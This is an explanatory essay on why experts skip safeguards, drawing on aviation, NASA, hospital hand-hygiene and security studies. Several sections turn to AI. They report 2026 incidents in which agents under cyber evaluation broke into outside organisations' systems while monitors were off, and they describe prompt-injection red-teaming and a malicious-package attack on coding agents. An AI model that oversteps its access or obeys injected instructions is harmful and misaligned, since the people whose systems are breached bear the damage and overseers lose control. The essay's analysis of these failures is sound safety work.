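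The result is impressive, but 50 alarms is a small number, and the definition of "actionable" may have improved the result. Any valid alarm that led to treatment or a consultation counted as actionable, and an alarm is more likely to lead to either if a nurse answers it at once. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. The experienced nurses may have been better at recognising harmless alarms, or they may have grown used to alarms, and we can't tell which from response times alone.

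Judging whether each override was appropriate has the opposite weakness, because it can make careless people look careful. If 70 per cent of a hospital's alerts don't matter, a doctor who overrides every one without reading it will be right 70 per cent of the time. In a survey that van der Sijs cites, 22 per cent of general practitioners admitted overriding drug interaction alerts without checking them. Reviewers may also accept a reason that the doctor never acts on. One of the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review was "will monitor", and people often fail to do what they intend.

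The share of real dangers that people miss is a better measure of neglect, but calculating it requires knowing which dangers were real. Anthropic's experimenters knew because they had planted the dangerous command themselves. This makes their test, though artificial, better evidence of inattention than users' 97 per cent approval rate for ordinary prompts, most of which they probably should approve.

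## Learning from shortcuts that did no harm

Someone who skips a safeguard usually saves time and nothing goes wrong, so skipping the next one feels a little safer. But when a danger is rare, good and bad shortcuts have the same result nearly every time.

If each use carries a chance p of harm, and one use doesn't affect the next, the chance of seeing no harm in n uses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how this works out for three levels of risk.

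| Chance of harm per use | No harm in 100 uses | No harm in 300 uses | No harm in 1,000 uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 97% | 90% |

If a shortcut has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm each time it is used, 74 per cent of people who use it 300 times will see no harm, compared with 97 per cent if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Most people would therefore have the same experience with either risk, even though one is ten times the other.

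As a rule of thumb, n harmless uses rule out only risks above 3/n, with about 95 per cent confidence. After 300 harmless uses, the risk could still easily be 1 in 200. The ten-second check in the earlier example breaks even at a risk of 1 in 13,000. To establish from personal experience that the risk is below that, someone would have to skip the check about 39,000 times without harm, which would take nearly eight years at 20 times per working day.

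### Risks learned from figures and from experience

Experts have usually read the statistics, so they know more than their own experience has taught them. But people treat a rare event differently depending on whether they have read its probability or learned about it from experience.

In the 2004 paper *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 Israeli students choices between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half read the odds. The others could sample each gamble's payoffs by clicking one of two buttons on a screen, as often as they liked, before making the choice that counted.

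One choice in the experiment resembles the decision to use a safeguard. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, a slightly larger loss on average. Among those who read the odds, 64 per cent accepted the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had sampled outcomes. In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less, and the gap between the groups averaged 36 percentage points.

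Small samples explain much of this. The typical student clicked only 15 times in total across the two buttons before choosing. In the problem above, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than its true rate, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent results, which seldom include a rare event. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75 per cent of choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent.

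Psychologists have argued over whether small samples alone explain why people underweight rare events. According to Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that the students had simply seen too few rare events. If so, a larger record would solve the problem. But Barron and Ursino think that people who learn from experience underweight rare events even when their samples are representative. That would mean even someone who has seen accidents at their true rate may take too little care.

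The experiment didn't test experts, or anyone who both knew the odds and had experience of the risk. Hertwig and colleagues suggest doctors as an example. A parent reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure. A doctor who had vaccinated 2,000 children would have about an 87 per cent chance of never having seen one.

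In that example, the doctor's calm probably reflects better judgement than the parent's alarm. People who only read about a rare danger tend to give it too much weight, and experience can correct this. But experience can also overcorrect, and the doctor's would feel much the same if the true rate were 1 in 3,000.

Aharonov‐Majar, Rajivan and colleagues (2020) designed a task closer to experts' work in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures*. Participants ran a simulated computer system and could buy an update that removed the risk of a security failure that would lose them 100 points. In one version the update cost 10 points, so it was worth buying if it removed more than a 10 per cent chance of failure. Giving this task to system administrators, and telling half of them the true failure rate, would show how much knowing the rate helps them keep buying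 the update after a run of periods without a failure.

### Lucky escapes

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people often treat a near miss as a success. They ought to learn more from it than from an uneventful day, because something went wrong and only chance prevented harm.

In one study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and much better than after a failure. The NASA participants made the same mistake as the students, even though their own work involved space missions.

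In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and attribute the riskier choices to a drop in felt risk. This would help explain how an expert can quote the correct odds and still act as if the danger had shrunk.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder an hour after its user has made a backup. The user can correctly conclude either that backups make agents safe to use or that the same command would have destroyed a week's work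 the day before, but only the second conclusion gives the user a reason to change anything.

Managers may influence which lesson people draw from a near miss. Design World describes a study of problems recorded during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff were more likely to recognise near misses when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. But leaders may also talk more about safety after a failure, when everyone is already more alert, so their emphasis may explain only part of the effect.

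### What NASA's engineers accepted

Normalisation of deviance is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how a group gradually comes to accept a departure from its standards because no harm has followed. Vaughan developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the joints of the booster rockets, had failed.

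Vaughan realised that the supposed safety violations by NASA's managers were "completely consistent with NASA rules", as Davies (1996) reported in *Risk in the rules*. She had started out believing the popular account, in which managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to their schedule, and changed her mind halfway through a year of reading testimony. In one of her examples, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, the presidential commission that investigated the accident thought managers had recklessly waived safety requirements, when they had used a formal procedure called a waiver.

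The deviance was in the shuttle's hardware. The design didn't allow for any erosion of the O-rings by hot gas, but erosion occurred on the second flight. Vaughan explains how engineers came to accept it in a chapter for a history published by NASA (2006). They inspected the damage, calculated how much more erosion the seal could withstand, and concluded that there was a margin of safety. Accepting the damage once set a precedent for accepting it again. The shuttle was also an experimental craft that had problems on every mission, so another one wasn't alarming in itself.

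Later flights were hard to interpret. Sometimes a flight with erosion was followed by one with less or none, and the engineers thought they had fixed the problem. When damage exceeded what they had learned to expect, the circumstances seemed to them too unusual to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that it looked like normal operation, and NASA moved it to a lower official risk category.

NASA held a formal review before every launch, at which other specialists could raise challenges. But the reviewers depended on the project engineers for information, so they usually confirmed the engineers' conclusions. Vaughan says in *System Effects* that NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget did not allow a thorough study of a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Because staff had followed all the rules, they were convinced that they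 had done everything possible to make the mission safe.

Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C). Thiokol's managers had overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA, and the engineers didn't have enough data to change NASA's mind.

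Pressure to launch therefore mattered, and someone can make a terrible decision while following every rule. But the engineers who accepted O-ring erosion over the years weren't committing violations as the term is used here. Stricter enforcement would probably not have saved Challenger, because the rules gave engineers a way to accept the damage.

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If every flight carried that risk, there was about a 70 per cent chance of completing the first 24 safely, so those successes were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

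The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 followed the same pattern. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and damaging the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight, and NASA treated the damage as a maintenance problem. This time engineers had not written a series of worried memos. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

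### A check that pilots stopped making

The pilots of a Gulfstream jet that crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, on 31 May 2014 are a better example of experts knowingly skipping a safeguard. They tried to take off with the gust lock on. This device protects a parked plane's control surfaces from wind by holding them still. The plane ran off the end of the runway and caught fire, and all seven people on board died.

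Pilots are supposed to release the lock before starting the engines, then move the controls through their full range to check that they are free. The crew did neither. The NTSB (2015), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found from the plane's recorder that they had skipped the complete check before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs. It concluded that they did this intentionally and out of habit.

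The pilots knew how to follow procedures. *The Normalization of Deviance*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, points out that they did so during training, safety audits and flight tests.

The NTSB couldn't ask the pilots why they skipped the check, but it suggests a likely explanation based on earlier research. When a check never turns up a problem, crews begin to think it matters less and put their effort into something else, until skipping it becomes normal. The two pilots had flown together almost exclusively for years, and one of them was the chief pilot, responsible for making sure the company's crews followed procedures.

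The pilots learned very little about what the check was for from about 170 takeoffs without completing it. As long as they had released the lock, the flight would usually have gone the same way with or without the check. Their record showed that they were good at remembering to release the lock, but not what would happen if they forgot.

They might still have survived if another safeguard had worked. With the lock on, a mechanism was supposed to stop the throttle from moving more than 6 degrees. According to the NTSB, tests on nine other planes of the same model found that the throttle could move three to four times that far. The pilots could also have stopped safely if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of the captain first saying that the lock was on.

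These pilots were extreme but not unique. The NTSB cites audits of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013 that found at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49 per cent of the flights. At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association then measured how often business pilots omitted the check the Bedford crew had skipped. *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check on 15.6 per cent of these flights and no check on 2.0 per cent.

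The true rates for business aviation may be higher, because the data came from operators that record and analyse their flights. Only about 1 per cent of business operators did so, and they are probably more careful than most. But the 15.6 per cent includes some minor lapses, because a pilot who moved one control not quite far enough counted as having made a partial check.

Crews made no check at all on an average of 2.8 per cent of flights before the crash and 1.5 per cent after pilots heard about it. The rate fell to a low of 0.9 per cent in October 2014 but had risen to 2.0 per cent by the end of 2015. Partial checks didn't become noticeably rarer, and they reached their highest monthly rate, 19.6 per cent, in August 2015.

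The crash may not explain all of the temporary improvement. The rate of flights with no check was unusually high in January 2013, at 6.3 per cent, which raised the average for the earlier period. A fatal accident caused by skipping this check seems to have made some pilots more careful for about a year, but to have had little effect on the much larger number who did only half the check.

### Rehberger's warning about AI agents

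In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Embrace The Red, 2025), security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially when agents act on it. Models don't always follow instructions, and an attacker may be trying to mislead them. But agents work most of the time, so companies let them do more and reduce human oversight. In a passage Willison quotes, Rehberger says organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

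Willison summarises normalisation of deviance as organisations "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". The popular version of Vaughan's theory is about ignoring protocols, but relaxing standards is closer to what happened at NASA.

Both versions can apply to AI. A company might test an agent, accept a certain rate of failure, and release it. If no disaster follows, the company has a precedent for giving the next version more freedom. As at NASA, this can go wrong without anyone breaking a rule. A developer who runs an agent in bypass mode on a work laptop, contrary to its documentation, is more like the Bedford pilots. Willison's habit of thinking "oh, it's fine" each time his computer comes to no harm is similar to theirs.

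The comparison with NASA is imperfect because coding agents are new and many of the rules for using them began as guesses. NASA had a written design that prohibited erosion, so engineers could tell that any erosion departed from it. When users of coding agents relax a rule, they may be lowering their standards or discovering that the rule was too strict. Rehberger's argument is strongest for prompt injection, because companies have known about that vulnerability from the start.

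### When a safe record is good evidence

Years without a disaster are some evidence that a danger is smaller than people feared. How much that evidence should change someone's mind depends on which risks that person is choosing between.

Suppose a developer thinks an agent ruins a project either once in 100 tasks or once in 10,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. After 300 tasks without trouble, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate, and the developer is right to relax. But if the two rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the same 300 tasks would bring the odds to only about 1.3 to 1. The experience would feel just as reassuring, even though it should barely change the developer's mind.

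Learning from a safe record therefore works well for mishaps that would have happened by now if they were common, and that do limited damage. A developer who has watched an agent rename files 3,000 times, in a project with good backups, can reasonably stop watching. It works less well in several situations that are common with agents:

- **The loss is severe.** If a mishap would cost 4,000 hours instead of 40, the ten-second check is worthwhile down to a risk of about 1 in 1.3 million. No individual will ever use an agent often enough to show that the risk is lower than that.
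- **Conditions change.** A new model, a larger task or wider access can make an old record irrelevant, as Yue found when she moved on from her trial inbox.
- **Someone is choosing when to attack.** The formula assumes a steady p, but an attacker can leave agents alone for years and then start as soon as it pays. The same hidden instructions might also reach thousands of users at once, so their separate safe records don't add up to thousands of independent pieces of evidence.
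- **The harm is hard to see.** Someone whose agent leaked a password last month may still count that session as a success.

Deliberate attacks test security better than waiting for an incident. Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios against recent Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If those attempts were independent, they would rule out a success rate above about 0.4 per cent for attacks of the same kind. But repeated attempts at one scenario probably aren't independent, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4 per cent.

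This is much stronger evidence than one developer's year without an incident, but real attackers can try something that wasn't on the list. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package before running some tests. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this, and wants more independent testing.

### Habits after the incidents of 2026

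Nobody seems to have published a comparison of users' permission settings before and after the agent incidents of 2026. Usage logs could provide one, but if people used bypass mode less after August, the reason might be the new auto mode default rather than fear.

Willison wrote in August that learning about newer models' ability to get through firewalls had inspired him to "double down" on finding a productive way to run agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm. He had voiced a similar intention in February.

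The business pilots' reaction is the best available guide to how developers would respond to a widely reported disaster. If developers respond the same way, the most reckless behaviour would decline for some months, but people who skim permission prompts would mostly keep skimming them. Developers might react less strongly than the pilots did, since an agent that deletes someone's email is far less frightening than a plane crash. Their reaction might also last longer, because changing a setting once takes less discipline than repeating a check before every flight.

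## Who gains and who pays when a safeguard is skipped

People who skip a safeguard keep the time they save, but they often bear only part of any harm. When their share of the loss (s in the cost formula) is small, even experts who judge the danger correctly and believe the safeguard works can gain more than they lose by skipping it.

### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that ordinary computer users are right to reject most security advice. He compared the time the advice takes with the losses it could prevent. If an attack hits 1 per cent of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average user loses six minutes a year. Advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow would then take more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

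Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. He estimated American losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million online adults. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, 33 cents pays for less than three minutes of work. If every user spent a minute a day checking web addresses, the time would cost $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses.

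Users bore less than 33 cents each, because banks refunded most victims. American rules limited a customer's liability to $50 for unauthorised transfers reported within two days, and a bank couldn't charge more even if the customer had been careless.

Herley also looked at browser warnings about certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. He found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved anyone from harm. Nearly all of them were for legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or didn't match the site's name. The warnings may have deterred one kind of attack, since criminals avoided them by using no certificate at all, but few users noticed when a certificate was missing.

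The $60 million loss occurred when many people were already taking some care, which weakens the argument. The figure is an upper limit on what extra advice could save, but it doesn't show what would happen if everyone dropped the precautions they already took. Herley also treats users' behaviour as evidence that the advice isn't worth the effort, but people who had never weighed the effort against the benefit would behave the same way.

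His figures are also 17 years old, and some precautions have become easier since. The typical user in his paper had 25 accounts and 6.5 passwords, so using a different password for each account would have meant remembering nearly four times as many. A password manager now removes most of that work.

### When an expert's lapse hurts other people

Herley calculates that checking for phishing isn't worth the time, either for one user or for all users together. When an expert has the power to do more damage, the result for that expert can be very different from the result for everyone together.

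Suppose an administrator's account controls an employer's network. The annual chance of an attack is still 1 per cent and the administrator would still spend 10 hours clearing up, but colleagues and customers would lose 10,000 hours. A precaution that reliably prevented the attack would be worth about 16 minutes a day to everyone together, but still only one second a day to the administrator. Herley's argument can explain why the administrator skips a daily one-minute check, but it doesn't justify skipping it.

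The case for skipping a safeguard is stronger when a lapse would hurt only the expert, as with a reused password on an old forum account. It also holds when a safeguard's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, even after counting everyone's losses. For example, a hospital alert that is almost always irrelevant may take more away from patient care than it adds.

Laws and contracts can make an organisation bear more of the loss it causes. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* lists legal requirements and requests from business partners among the incentives to install security updates, and suggests that important companies in a supply chain could write patching requirements into their agreements. But a fine or a lost contract hurts the employer, and it changes an administrator's incentives only if managers respond by giving the administrator more time for patching or judging the work differently.

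### Blame for outages and pressure to keep up

An administrator who installs a patch that crashes a live service is easy to blame, because the crash follows the patch. A breach from a skipped patch is rarer and may be discovered months later. By then, the attacker, the software's maker and a manager who refused to allow downtime may share the blame.

This difference can reverse the decision in the earlier patching example. When attackers were already using the flaw, waiting a week saved an average of one hour and lost five, so the organisation should have patched at once. But if the administrator expects all the blame for a bad patch and a tenth of the blame for a breach, waiting saves them the equivalent of one hour and loses them half an hour. Waiting is better for them unless they expect at least a fifth of the blame for a breach.

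The evidence that administrators reason this way is mostly indirect. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management (2022)* examined 132 delayed patching tasks, recorded by eight teams in two healthcare organisations, and traced the delays to technology, people and the organisation. Tiefenau and colleagues cite research finding that time constraints and institutional factors often led administrators to configure systems insecurely. These findings show that administrators' working conditions affect how they handle security, but not how much of that effect comes from fear of blame.

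Clinicians face a similar imbalance. Everyone on a ward can see that a nurse is running late, but an infection that appears days later is hard to trace to one pair of unwashed hands. The time saved can also go to a patient, as when a nurse skips a scan to reach someone in pain. The earlier studies of barcode scanning and hand-cleaning linked heavier workloads to more skipped steps, but they don't distinguish between pressure from managers and pressure from patients who need help.

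### Signs about staff and signs about patients

*It's Not All About Me* (Grant and Hofmann, 2011) tested whether clinicians in an American hospital would respond more to a warning about their own health than to one about their patients' health, as they would if they cared only about their own losses.

Researchers randomly assigned one of three signs to each of 66 soap and gel dispensers in a hospital. One sign read "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases." Another replaced "you" with "patients". The third, written by the hospital's managers, read "Gel in, wash out." Staff didn't know about the experiment. A team weighed the dispensers' contents to measure how much people used in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the signs went up.

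| Sign | Soap or gel used before | Soap or gel used after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protects patients | 37% | 54% |
| Protects you | 35% | 34% |
| Gel in, wash out | 38% | 40% |

Gel use rose by 45 per cent at the dispensers with the patient sign and didn't change reliably at the others. But weighing the gel couldn't show who had used it, and staff might have read a sign at one dispenser and cleaned their hands at another.

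Nine months later, Grant and Hofmann ran a second experiment in eight other units of the hospital, matched in four pairs. One unit in each pair got the patient sign and the other got the staff sign. Observers with nursing training secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after contact with patients. The hand-cleaning rate rose from 81 to 89 per cent in units with the patient sign and stayed at 80 per cent in units with the staff sign.

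This second result is less certain than it looks from the percentages. The difference between the two groups after the signs went up was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers compared only eight units, although they found the same pattern after adjusting for unit.

The results for doctors are also less clear than the overall figures. Doctors' rate rose from 72 to 93 per cent with the sign about patients, but it also rose from 73 to 88 per cent with the sign about their own health. The second rise is based on 38 observations and could easily be due to chance. The overall rate with that sign stayed flat partly because the rate fell among technicians, pharmacists and other support staff. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that doctors in particular ignore warnings about themselves.

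Grant and Hofmann think health workers overestimate their own immunity, partly because workers can remember many times when they didn't wash their hands and stayed well. They expected staff to be more realistic about the risk to patients, who are vulnerable by definition. The experiments didn't test that explanation, and each followed staff for only two weeks after the signs went up.

A much larger trial found no lasting benefit from signs emphasising how hand-cleaning helps patients. Vander Weg, Perencevich and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs*, put these signs in 58 units of nine American veterans' hospitals. Over about six months, staff cleaned their hands on 50.1 per cent of occasions when entering a room, compared with 48.9 per cent before the signs went up, and on 65.2 per cent when leaving, compared with 63.8 per cent. Neither change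 was statistically significant.

The trial tested whether changing the signs regularly would keep people's attention, so it didn't include a sign about staff's own health. It doesn't contradict the finding that one wording works better than another. But it covered more than 32,000 opportunities to clean hands, compared with 567 in Grant and Hofmann's second experiment, and it makes it unlikely that patient-focused signs alone have a large, lasting effect.

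van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen (2021), in *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, tried two messages about patients in a Dutch hospital. Posters in one ward presented hand-cleaning as a moment of care for the patient, and posters in another gave facts about infections, such as that 1 patient in 20 catches one in hospital. A third ward had no posters. Hand-cleaning rose by 21 percentage points in one of the poster wards and 36 in the other. A week after the researchers removed the posters, it had fallen by 14 points in the ward with the message about care, but not in the ward with the facts. With one ward per message and 348 observations in total, local events could have produced much of the difference.

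Clinicians probably count some of their patients' losses as their own, so a formula based only on personal loss understates their reasons to take care. Punishing them for lapses may also be less effective than the formula implies. Van Roekel and colleagues cite research in which professionals followed a protocol because they were persuaded it was useful, rather than because managers enforced it rigidly. But concern for patients doesn't give a nurse more time, and Grant and Hofmann cite a 1973 study in which time pressure made people less likely to help others, even when they had good intentions.

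### Safeguards switched off inside AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability. Both companies ran the tests without safeguards they use in their public products.

OpenAI (2026) said the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking were "intentionally not enabled" because the evaluation was meant to estimate the models' maximum cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse, but kept their safety training.

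The companies got the test results, while outsiders bore some of the risk. OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models reached three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report hadn't noticed.

*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, as telling a Washington briefing in September that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed." Chan called running models with cyber safeguards off "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents", but did not name any. He also said that the safety evaluations companies publish may not represent how they have used a model.

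Anthropic had already given the main defence in July, saying that it runs such tests without the usual safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. To decide how strong its filters should be, a company needs to know what the model could do for a criminal who got around them. Testing with every filter on shows only how well the filters work. Anthropic added that this kind of testing is safe only if the company contains the model properly. In its own tests, a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left internet access open.

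The defence works well for safeguards that stop a model from attempting an attack, but it is much weaker for monitoring, because people can usually watch a test without making the model less capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, weren't running on the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had improved the system using lessons from the incident. Even so, OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all evaluations where its more capable models use tools, so it evidently believes it can monitor a test and still get a useful measurement.

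Chan's criticism seems too broad if it means that models inside these companies generally ran without safeguards. OpenAI says it was already monitoring a significant majority of its staff's use of coding agents. Anthropic describes similar monitoring, with sandboxes or automatic review for the most autonomous agents, and says its gap was in evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. But these are the companies' own accounts, and Chan was partly complaining that outsiders have to rely on them.

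### A company's decision and an employee's shortcut

A company's decision to run a test with safeguards off is closer to NASA's formal waivers, which let people accept a danger without breaking a rule. An engineer who follows that decision isn't committing a violation in Reason's sense, and stricter discipline for engineers wouldn't have turned the safeguards on. The open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, however, was an error, because neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about it.

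The need to measure a model's full ability doesn't excuse an employee who runs a coding agent in bypass mode on a work laptop to save time, because that employee isn't measuring anything.

Individual judgement did matter at other points. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. They were judging an alarm, which is different from knowingly breaking a rule. Stopping would have interrupted colleagues' work, and most alarms come to nothing, but there is no public evidence that this influenced them.

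OpenAI now expects staff in that position to pause the activity when the most severe alerts arrive, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone who stops a colleague's experiment over a false alarm can cite this rule, so they should have less reason to fear blame.

Anthropic had a comparable problem with the simulated tasks it uses to train models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than its systems could vet them. When automated monitors flagged a task as faulty, human reviewers decided what to do, and they sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. Anthropic doesn't say whether the reviewers were rushed. But the backlog came from how fast the company chose to produce tasks, so telling reviewers to be more careful would have solved only part of the problem.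 In April, Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for repair.

### Competition between laboratories

Safeguards can slow research, and a company that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI said in July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". By late August it had paused some training, kept its largest planned run of one type on hold, and reported significant costs and delays.

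An AI company that delays its work for a safeguard loses time and falls behind its rivals. If all the companies agree to the same delay, each still loses time but keeps its place. Someone can therefore consistently want all the companies to slow down together but oppose slowing down alone.

In August, Anthropic said that a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions is different from an industry-wide process to prevent "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to pace development.

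These statements are good evidence that people at the companies worry about competition, but weaker evidence that competition caused any particular lapse. A company gives up little by asking for a rule that would also bind its rivals, and asking can make its own choices look forced by competition.

Neither company said in its accounts of the July incidents that it had switched off safeguards because of a rival. Even a company with no competitors would need to measure what its models could do. Competition more plausibly contributed to the gaps in monitoring and led Anthropic to produce training tasks faster than it could check them. But this is an inference, and the companies may simply have underestimated the danger. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional targets can appear low-risk, and that it needed to change how it thinks about such threats.

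Despite competition, Anthropic slowed some of its work before the July incidents. In a security effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Much of that effort protected things whose loss would hurt Anthropic directly, such as its models and its customers' data. It missed the outside evaluations, where other organisations bore much of the harm. This fits the idea that companies take more care over losses they would bear themselves, though Anthropic may also have missed the evaluations because they looked harmless.

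## Colleagues, rank and confidence in one's own skill

Colleagues' behaviour affects whether an expert uses a safeguard because it is evidence of what is safe and because departing from it risks disapproval. A new developer who sees the team's most senior engineer running a coding agent in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, may conclude that it is safe, since the senior engineer presumably knows the risks. Psychologists call this social proof. Or the newcomer may still think bypass mode is dangerous but use it anyway to avoid looking slow or timid. At home, where there are no colleagues to impress, the newcomer will probably use it only if they believe it is safe.

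Colleagues' experience can be good evidence. If ten colleagues have each given an agent 300 tasks without harm, their 3,000 tasks rule out a risk above about 1 in 1,000, whereas one person's 300 tasks rule out only a risk above 1 in 100. This holds only if they would have noticed and mentioned any harm. The mere fact that all ten use bypass mode is much weaker evidence, because nine of them may have copied the tenth.

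### When a senior colleague doesn't wash

Lankford, Zembower and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Role Models and Hospital Design on the Hand Hygiene*, studied staff at a Chicago hospital before and after it moved to a new building. Trained observers followed them into patients' rooms for a total of 45 hours and recorded whether staff washed their hands on 721 occasions that called for it. The researchers ranked senior doctors highest, followed by junior doctors, nurses, technicians and housekeepers.

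The table compares the odds of washing in company with the odds for someone who entered the room alone.

| Situation | Occasions | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 291 | 1.0 |
| With a peer who washed | 48 | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.3) |
| With a higher-ranking person who washed | 64 | 0.8 (0.4 to 1.3) |
| Highest-ranking person in the room | 144 | 0.6 (0.4 to 1.0) |
| With a peer who didn't wash | 41 | 0.4 (0.2 to 1.0) |
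| With a higher-ranking person who didn't wash | 111 | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.5) |

In a simpler comparison, other staff washed on 12 of the 89 occasions (13 per cent) when a higher-ranking colleague didn't, and on 39 per cent of all other occasions.

Lankford and colleagues concluded that role models matter most when they set a bad example. But the numbers for good examples are small, and the confidence intervals don't rule out a moderate benefit.

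Copying may not explain all of the effect of bad examples either. The highest-ranking person in a group had no superior to copy but may also have washed less than someone alone, though that difference could be due to chance. Groups may be more rushed when they visit patients, for example on a ward round, which would lead both senior and junior staff to skip washing. The researchers adjusted for glove use, patient contact, invasive procedures and the building, but not for how rushed the visit was. After these adjustments, staff alongside a senior or peer who didn't wash still had only 0.4 times the odds of washing that other staff had.

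*Understanding Hand Hygiene Behavior in a Public Hospital in Benin* reports interviews suggesting that some staff copied the physicians they saw at work, often picking up poor habits.

### Colleagues who might be watching

*Do Peer Effects Improve Hand Hygiene Adherence among Healthcare Workers?* (Monsalve, Pemmaraju and colleagues, 2014) measured hand hygiene with sensors instead of human observers. Staff in a 20-bed intensive care unit in Iowa wore badges that detected nearby colleagues, and the dispensers outside patients' rooms recorded each use. Over ten days, the system registered 47,694 entries and exits.

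Staff cleaned their hands on 20.9 per cent of these occasions when they were alone and 27.9 per cent when they had come within about four metres of a colleague in the surrounding minute. The rate rose further with more colleagues nearby, but by less each time. Doctors cleaned their hands 12 per cent of the time when alone and 20 per cent with one colleague nearby. For nurses, the rates were 21 and 25 per cent. The 12 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 105 occasions. All the rates are probably too low, since the system did not record the use of dispensers inside the rooms.

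When several people stand near a dispenser, the system can credit the wrong one, which could overstate how often people clean their hands when others are nearby. Monsalve and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for matching people to dispensers, and the association remained. It also remained when they compared each worker's behaviour at different moments in the same shift, so it doesn't just reflect conscientious people spending more time in groups.

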